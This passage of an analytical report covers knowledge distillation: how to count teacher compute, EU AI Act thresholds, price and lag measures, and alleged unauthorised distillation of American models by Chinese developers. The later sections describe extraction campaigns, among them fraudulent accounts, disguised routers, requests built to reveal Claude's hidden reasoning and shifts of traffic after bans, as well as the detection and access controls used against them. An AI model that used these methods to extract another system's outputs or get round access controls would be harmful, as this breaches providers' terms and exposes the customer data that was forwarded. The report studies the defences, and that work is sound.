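| All | 1.4× | 1.0× | 0.6× |

These figures leave out the compute used to run the teacher, which was probably small. The 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation for Alibaba's 8B model would equal 1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's pre-training compute if the GPUs were Nvidia H100s running at peak speed.

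If the flagship is the only teacher, the three conventions imply that the compute requirement fell by 53×, 15× or 1.8× a year. The check supports the 60× estimate only if the teacher's compute is counted as zero, as it is in an estimate of catch-up.

The last cell of the table, 0.6×, means that the newer model appears to have taken more compute than the older one. Counting the compute of every model that helped to make the newer one would guarantee this result, however good the new methods were. Alibaba used the assistant version of Qwen2.5-72B to select the questions for the flagship's first stage of reasoning training and later to grade some of its answers, so the newer model's total would include the older model's 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

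### Where the saving came from

The report's tables show how much of the saving existed before the final distillation. The Qwen Team tested the base versions of both models, which had only been pre-trained, on the same 15 benchmarks. The older model scored higher on 10 of them, but the averages were almost equal, at 70.2 for the older model and 69.5 for the newer one. The newer model had therefore nearly caught up, with a twelfth of the compute, before it was distilled from any larger Qwen3 model.

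Post-training then took it well past the older model.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, assistant version | Qwen3-30B-A3B, after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.9% | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 65.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 62.6% |
| LiveBench | 51.4% | 74.3% |

Part of this gain comes from reasoning at length, which the older model doesn't do. But the 12× is a ratio of training compute, so it doesn't measure how far one model outscores the other. Counting the teacher's training compute against the 12× is therefore misleading, because it reduces a saving that the base model already had and leaves out the higher scores that the teacher did help to produce.

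Qwen3-14B helps explain the 12×. Alibaba trained it on the same data as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but with all 14 billion parameters active. Its base version averages 68.7 on the 15 benchmarks and took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.6 times less than Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion active parameters, which reduced the compute by a further 4.7×, for a total of about 12×. Most of the saving therefore came from the change of architecture, and better data and all other changes together account for only about 2.6×.

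Older models may have contributed to that 2.6×. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 and its specialised versions for mathematics and code to generate trillions of tokens of pre-training text, such as textbooks and worked questions. Alibaba's report doesn't give the sizes of these models. Generating each trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP with a 72-billion-parameter model, or 22% of the student's own training compute, but only about 2% with a 7-billion-parameter model. It is also unclear whether this was distillation in the strict sense, because the student's finished base model was about as good as the largest Qwen2.5 model.

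### Accounting rules for regulators

Regulators have to make the same choice, because some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, counts the compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the total. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the Act does not address distillation from an existing model.

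Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed rule in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wrote the study for the European Commission's research centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would count any computation that directly updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. For a teacher that doesn't change, they would count the compute used to run it but not to train it. They would leave out synthetic text altogether, since other developers could reuse it and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests counting it.

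Their test doesn't fit distillation as neatly as they suggest. They list a teacher's probabilities among the inputs that depend on the student. But a fixed teacher assigns the same probabilities to a web page whichever student is learning from them, and a developer can store and reuse them. Only on-policy grading depends on the student. If regulators applied the test literally, they would have to leave out the teacher's work during pre-training, which is where it uses the most compute.

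In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including the compute used to train a teacher. They would exempt models and data that others have released openly, because the compute behind them is hard to trace and everyone has access to them. To close a loophole, they suggest that the exemption might not cover models and data the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Developers would have to estimate the compute behind answers they buy from another company.

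Under this rule, a developer that trains its own teacher counts all of the teacher's compute, while one that downloads an equally good teacher counts none of it. That makes sense for a law about what each developer does, but it would be a poor way to measure progress, because similar students would appear more or less efficient depending on who trained their teachers.

Casper and colleagues illustrate their concern with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of R1, which had helped to teach V3. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater. However, DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, so adding all of R1's cost would count the base model twice. Only R1's additional training is a new cost, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as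 the base model's pre-training.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, has its own guidelines. Casper and colleagues say these guidelines count only the end-to-end training of the model and leave out discarded branches of development, and argue that this lets developers move much of a project's compute into exempt activities. Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches, arguing that such experiments advance the field in general more than any one model.

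### How a student stays below a threshold

In a made-up example, a developer trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. The developer then trains a student with 20 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher could write 10 billion tokens of worked answers or supply probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens of pre-training text.

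| What the rule counts | Total if the teacher writes answers | Total if the teacher supplies probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The student's run only | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Also running the teacher, but not synthetic text (Erben and colleagues) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| All of the developer's compute (Casper and colleagues) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the rule covers only the student's run, which Epoch AI describes as the usual practice, the student stays well below the threshold in either case. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the outcome depends on the method of distillation, and a developer could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by having the teacher write text. Adding the compute used to write that text, as recital 111 suggests, would make no practical difference here, because it is only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

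Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that sells only the student and never releases the teacher, which they call an "incognito" model. The teacher is still over the threshold, so the plan works only if regulators don't look for unreleased models.

One of their two remedies is to regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. This closes the gap but also covers students that learned very little. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student did not score far above chance on GPQA Diamond, and the rule would cover an equally weak student if its teacher exceeded the threshold.

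The other remedy is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to about 10×, which would lower the European threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. But part of their evidence concerns parameter counts, not training compute. A chart in their paper shows the best distilled models matching others with 60% less compute, which is a factor of 2.5 and would lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-14B, which used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, would be above the first threshold but below the second.

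Full counting has the opposite problem. If both of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models taught Qwen3-30B-A3B, its total under full counting is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would exceed the European threshold, although neither teacher does and the student's own training run is only about a nineteenth of the total.

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the present one covers too many models that pose no systemic risk. A higher threshold would make it easier to miss a capable student. They point to the Act's safeguard that lets regulators classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reports. Both well-distilled students and models with better training recipes would fit that description.

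### What developers would have to disclose

The Qwen3 report is unusually open, but it still leaves out much of what a reliable correction would require.

| Information | What it is needed for | Does the Qwen3 report give it? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's active parameters and training tokens | The student's own run | Yes |
| Every teacher, including unreleased ones | The teacher's training compute | Two named, but not matched to students |
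| Number of students | Dividing the teacher's cost | Yes, six at release |
| Tokens that the teacher wrote, scored or discarded | The cost of running the teacher | No |
| Which models wrote pre-training text, and how much | The contribution of earlier models | Model families, and "trillions" of tokens |
| Results of the same recipe without a teacher | The distillation factor | Only for one stage of post-training |

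Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. That report would supply most of the rows. However, a developer that distils from a rival's closed model could report how many tokens it bought but not the teacher's size or training compute, which only the rival knows.

Even complete reports would contain some error. Developers can calculate compute from parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. For 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They therefore recommend reporting both and using the geometric mean. The saving for Qwen3-30B-A3B is also 1.4× when the flagship's training is counted in full, so the whole saving could be measurement error if a researcher used a different method for each model.

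The last row of the table matters most for measuring frontier progress, and compute accounting can't replace it. Repeating a full commercial run without the teacher would be expensive, but smaller runs at several scales, each done with and without the teacher, would show whether the distillation factor rises or falls with scale.

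## Falling prices and followers' catching up

Two other common measures of AI progress are the price of using a model of a given quality and the number of months by which followers trail the frontier. A good student model lowers the price and shortens the lag, but both measures also leave out the compute spent on its teacher.

### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by about 5× to 10× a year. Part of this fall came from cheaper computing hardware and price competition between sellers rather than from better models. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can host, so prices should stay fairly close to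 the cost of running them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining fall of about 3× a year.

That figure is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools it with other estimates of efficiency and gives 3.22× a year for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. It notes that the rate depends strongly on the score chosen, and it puts the hardware gain at about 1.3× a year. Multiplying 3× by 1.3× gives a price fall of about 4× a year for open models. The remaining 1.3× to 2.6× of the headline figure would then come from competition and other differences between open and closed models.

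Meanwhile, the price of running the best models rose by 3× to 18× a year because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer.

The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls when a smaller model reaches it, and developers often make such models by distillation. Price is a good measure for customers, who don't care what the teacher model cost, but it is misleading when researchers use its fall to measure how much methods have improved.

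The estimate from prices, 3× a year, is close to the older 3× estimate from training compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes this as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. He thinks the training figures are misleading. Apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, he guesses that better learning algorithms made training less than 10× more efficient between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He accepts the price figure but proposes that distillation explains most of it.

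### Whether distillation lowers prices once or every year

According to Byrnes, distillation lowers prices every year because better teachers keep producing better students. The commenter mentioned earlier thinks it helps only once, after which small and large models improve together.

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these accounts apart. Suppose that in year 0, before anyone uses distillation, a model needs 90 billion active parameters to reach a certain score. Developers adopt distillation in year 1, and the size needed falls to a third of its previous value every year.

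| Year | Size needed with a teacher, on either account | Size needed without one, if better teachers keep adding gains | Size needed without one, if distillation helps only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No teacher yet | 90 billion | 90 billion |
| 1 | 30 billion | 90 billion | 90 billion |
| 2 | 10 billion | 90 billion | 30 billion |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 90 billion | 10 billion |

If the strongest version of Byrnes's claim is right, only the teachers improve, and the advantage of having one grows from 3× to 9× and then 27×. If the commenter is right, the advantage stays at 3×, and other methods account for the whole fall after year 1. The public prices of distilled models are the same in both cases. The two accounts differ only in the size of models trained without a teacher.

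In the comments, Byrnes defended his view with a thought experiment. One developer distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better Claude model into a student with 40 billion. The second student might match the first because its better teacher makes up for its smaller size. The commenter accepted that this could keep lowering prices, but asked whether such gains should count as better data or better algorithms.

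The commenter had also predicted that Google's small Flash model would show about as much improvement as the larger Pro model between generations 2.5 and 3. On Epoch AI's capability index, Flash gained 10.6 points and Pro gained 6.7. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the full model gained more than the mini version, 6.1 points compared with 3.2. These scores are imprecise, with an interval about 14 points wide for Gemini 3 Flash, and they show no clear tendency for small models to catch up with large ones or fall behind.

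Even a constant difference would not settle the matter, because students that inherit their teachers' gains would also improve in step with them. The reason the teacher improved matters more. A small model trained alone would not have shared a gain that came from more compute, but it could have used a better recipe that the teacher's developer found.

Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could distil an old teacher and a new one into identical students, and they could train models of the same size without a teacher using each year's recipe. If Byrnes is right, the students should differ greatly and the models without teachers should improve little. His explanation also implies that prices would soon stop falling if the best models stopped improving. Splitting the price data for open models by whether the developer reports a teacher would be a cheaper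 check, although many developers don't say.

Prices can fall quickly without distillation, as one of Byrnes's own examples shows. Nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. By Byrnes's rough estimate, 6× of this came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations for particular hardware and 8× from better data. Excluding the gain from cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or about 1.9× a year.

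Distillation probably contributes to the 3×, since developers of small open models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 report using it. But Byrnes doesn't measure how much it contributes, and nobody can work that out from the price data. Until experiments measure distillation's share, the 3× is weak support for any estimate of frontier progress.

### How far followers trail the frontier

A follower's lag is usually the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI measured this lag for open-weight models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared each day's best open model with the best models overall on earlier dates, and found the most recent date on which the best overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

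This method favors the open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in capability was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year, so 8 points correspond to about seven months, which is closer to the result of the stricter test.

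*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer comparison, using an Artificial Analysis index designed to stay comparable over time. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost three months further behind.

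The lag is longer on some specialised tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), with closed models on cyberattack tasks. GLM-5.2 was about level with a model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only with one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for its successor, GLM-5.3. Another example, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

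| Comparison | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka, general capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, general capability | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| AISI, cyberattack tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cyberattack tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
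| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, but 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are very few data points for a trend.

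In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's comparison, which used a different index, still showed a lag of three months.

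All these figures are more likely to understate the lag than overstate it. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading developers also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one.

### Making up for a tenfold compute disadvantage

Lags of a few months are surprising given how little compute the followers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, considers three ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage: finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' output. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, so a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves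 the gap at tenfold.

Epoch AI doubts that followers find better methods faster. Scarce compute does push followers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has developed several notable techniques. But developers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and leaders have far more of it for experiments. Leaders also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. And some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs.

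Copying a method is faster than inventing it. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply reuse finished recipes. Copying helps the leaders too, especially when followers publish their methods and weights.

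Distillation favours followers more clearly, since leaders have no stronger model to learn from, but Epoch AI doubts that it saves a factor of ten across broad capabilities. Distillation factors of 2, 4 and 8 would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in training compute to 5×, 2.5× and 1.25×, respectively. The tenfold gap in spending also includes the costs of experiments and serving customers, which distillation does less to reduce.

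However, a follower can combine these savings. If it gains a factor of 4 from distillation and another factor of 2 from copying methods that the leader had to discover by experiment, only 1.25× remains. Epoch AI considers all three routes together and still thinks that followers probably can't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that a breakthrough like reasoning models might let them. It attributes the roughly constant lag to the difference in compute between leaders and followers, which has not changed much either.

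### Kimi K3

Three months after that analysis, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It cost $0.94 per task on the index, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. The overall score obscures K3's higher hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge, 51% compared with 39% for its predecessor, although K3 also answered more questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

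Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, took K3 as evidence that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He thinks Moonshot succeeded by doing the same things as the leading American companies, including improving its architectures, data and training environments. He adds that Chinese developers had fewer customers to serve and could put more of their compute into training, and that catching up costs less than exploring new directions.

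K3's high scores don't show where its abilities came from, since a model trained well on another model's outputs could have achieved them too. Lambert also cites Moonshot's claim that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. But Moonshot attributes that gain partly to "refined training and data recipes", which may include text from other models, so the figure doesn't rule out a contribution from distillation.

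The release dates support Lambert better. No publicly available model had scored above 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for some late post-training, but for most of K3's development no stronger public teacher was available on this measure. Weaker models could still have taught it particular skills.

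This argument depends on which index is used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's capability index, between the scores of two OpenAI models released in February and March. That put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. If the larger gap is right, stronger teachers would have been available for several months. K3 also did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

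scaling01 argues that some of the progress of Chinese models comes from distillation, without claiming to know how much. Between August and October 2025, Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. But the same analysis offers other explanations. Catching up is easier than leading, developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and the comparison covers only the two fastest-growing Chinese developers. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese developers as a group are not catching up at all.

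One proposed test of how heavily followers rely on distillation uses subjects that closed models refuse to discuss, such as cyberattacks. Followers that rely heavily on it should be weaker at these subjects because the refusals leave them little to copy. scaling01 points out that GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks.

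The result fits the prediction, but it has other possible causes. GLM-5.2's developers reported many of the coding scores themselves, and the simulated attacks are long tasks for which a model may need a lot of reinforcement learning of its own. Open models are also about seven months behind on the IKEA test, even though no company restricts questions about furniture. AISI also found that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open models, which refusals alone would not explain.

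K3 therefore weakens the claim that followers can only copy. However, the size of Moonshot's distillation factor can't be inferred from K3. K3 is also consistent with Epoch AI's view that distillation leaves followers short of the frontier, since it was behind the frontier on every general index mentioned here.

### What a short lag says about distillation

Developers can trail the frontier by only a few weeks without copying anyone's outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about a month after Claude Fable 5 and scored one point lower, and the obvious explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar resources and work on similar problems. In Raschka's comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Meta used an unusually large amount of compute for a model of that ability, which could explain the short lag.

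The lag also depends on business decisions. It shrinks if a leading developer delays a release, and the lag of open models would end as soon as the leading developer published its weights. Epoch AI notes that companies have moved both toward and away from openness.

When a follower does use a teacher, its lag understates how long it would have needed alone. Suppose that a follower's methods and compute together make its training g times as effective each year. Without a teacher, it would need D times as much effective compute to reach the same score, where D is the distillation factor. The additional delay in months is

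12 · ln D / ln g

Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that methods improve by 6× a year. At that rate, if the follower's compute stays the same, a factor of 4 corresponds to 9.3 months of progress, so a follower that trails by 4 months with a teacher would trail by about 13 without one. The lag without a teacher would be about 9 months with a factor of 2 and about 18 with a factor of 8. If the follower also tripled its compute every year, a factor of 4 would correspond to only 5.8 months, and the lag would be about 10 months.

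These figures don't predict what a restriction would achieve, because open models would still be available as teachers. They do show that a developer's lag is a poor measure of its independent ability. K3 trailed by roughly five months on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot would have needed about the same time alone if Lambert is right that distillation contributed almost nothing, but more than a year at the 6× rate if K3's distillation factor was 4.

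## Existing rules and proposals on distilling from other companies' models

American developers and officials accuse Moonshot and at least six other Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model in breach of that developer's terms. By early December 2026, the US government had responded with a memorandum, threats of sanctions and several bills, but distillation remained legal.

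### What American developers allege

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House select committee on China about DeepSeek. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees using disguised third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. That week, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a similar warning about its Gemini models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that Google described the actors as "commercially motivated" but did not name them.

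Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies gained access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

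Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

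The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, though the two counts may not cover the same period. The September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, including Zhipu, which Anthropic says used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect Claude's reasoning.

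| Developer | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
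| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million, May to July | Written reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Written reasoning |

For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's students on 800,000 samples. If every exchange gave one training example, MiniMax collected about 16 times as many. The number of useful examples is probably much smaller, because an AI agent can need many exchanges to finish a single task. Even so, Anthropic says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these improved a student significantly.

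According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to serve their own customers, secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included customers' names, company data and working passwords. The exchange counts are therefore only an upper limit on how much of Claude's output these developers trained on.

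In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Their report, summarised in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), described the Chinese government as "likely" to know about it. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

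### The replies and the independent evidence

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have collected Claude's outputs, provided they contributed little to K3's improvements.

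The best independent evidence concerns the general practice of distilling from other companies' models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and company and government documents for an article that The Straits Times also ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for the company's smaller Qwen models.

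These documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. They don't confirm the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, which involve fraudulent accounts and far more text. The evidence for those campaigns comes mainly from the companies making the accusations. They compete with the companies they accuse, and only they can inspect their own logs. Anthropic says that, in some cases, other firms saw the same actors on their platforms. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. The US agencies' report supports the accusations, but the US government is a party to the dispute.

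Logs are also better evidence of what a developer collected than of what it did with the data. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic may have good grounds, since it also says Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems where Alibaba develops its models, but outsiders cannot check this.

It is even more doubtful whether the collected text explains the followers' results. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one of several factors.

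### Contract terms and licences

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their models' output. Reuters reports that OpenAI's restriction has exceptions and that Anthropic allows such training with permission. In its February letter, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said customers may not use its outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities".

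Terms like these don't cover every use of a model's output. A company that uses GPT to write examples for a small customer-service model may not be competing with OpenAI. Alibaba's use of GPT-4o to train Qwen is much closer to what the restriction describes, although its researchers published the work and Reuters reported no hidden accounts. Shanghai Jiao Tong's experiment is harder to classify, because a university improved another company's model for research.

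A developer that breaks the terms can lose its account and be sued for damages. Neither does much to deter a company that uses false names and operates from a country where the seller doesn't do business. A contract also binds only those who accept it. According to Anthropic, some developers buy stored conversations from resellers, and these buyers may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the September accusations, says that ByteDance forbade distillation because it had learned from TikTok how quickly a commercial dispute with the United States can become political.

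Developers that release their models' weights can set conditions on distillation through a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3, released in April 2024, barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama's outputs. Three months later, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this but required anyone who released the resulting model to start its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil from it.

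American developers also train on data generated by Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi's licence permitted this, the distillation from Kimi was authorised.

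### Limits on access

Because contracts are hard to enforce, sellers also try to make unauthorised distillation difficult. Anthropic looks for requests that arrive in large numbers, follow repetitive patterns and concentrate on a few valuable skills. It has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic may also ask customers in restricted countries to prove their identity.

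Hiding a model's reasoning limits what a customer can copy. Anthropic now shows a summary of the reasoning by default, so customers get the answer and a general explanation but not the full reasoning. In October it also restricted changes to conversation history and separated its models more strictly from each other, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

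These measures have not stopped the practice. Anthropic says that one developer tested more than 12,000 requests designed to reveal Claude's reasoning, and that a few succeeded. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to other accounts. Access controls also do not affect conversations that resellers have already stored.

Anthropic shares technical signs of such campaigns with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. Other large Western developers have also pledged to work together, but cooperation between competitors carries legal risks that one of the bills in Congress is meant to reduce.

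### What existing law covers

No single US law covers everything that Anthropic calls a "distillation attack". The Huxiu commentary argues that the term combines a breach of contract, the use of fraudulent accounts and the secret forwarding of customers' data. Different laws apply to each, and a developer could do any one of them without the others.

Copyright gives AI companies little protection against distillation. US copyright law protects works by human authors, so a company may have no copyright in text that its model wrote. The law also protects the wording of a text but not the facts or methods in it, and a student model that learns to solve equations needn't reproduce its teacher's wording. A company has a better claim to copyright in its software, but distillation doesn't copy that. Anthropic has itself faced copyright claims, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors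 over pirated copies of their books, according to Fortune (2026).

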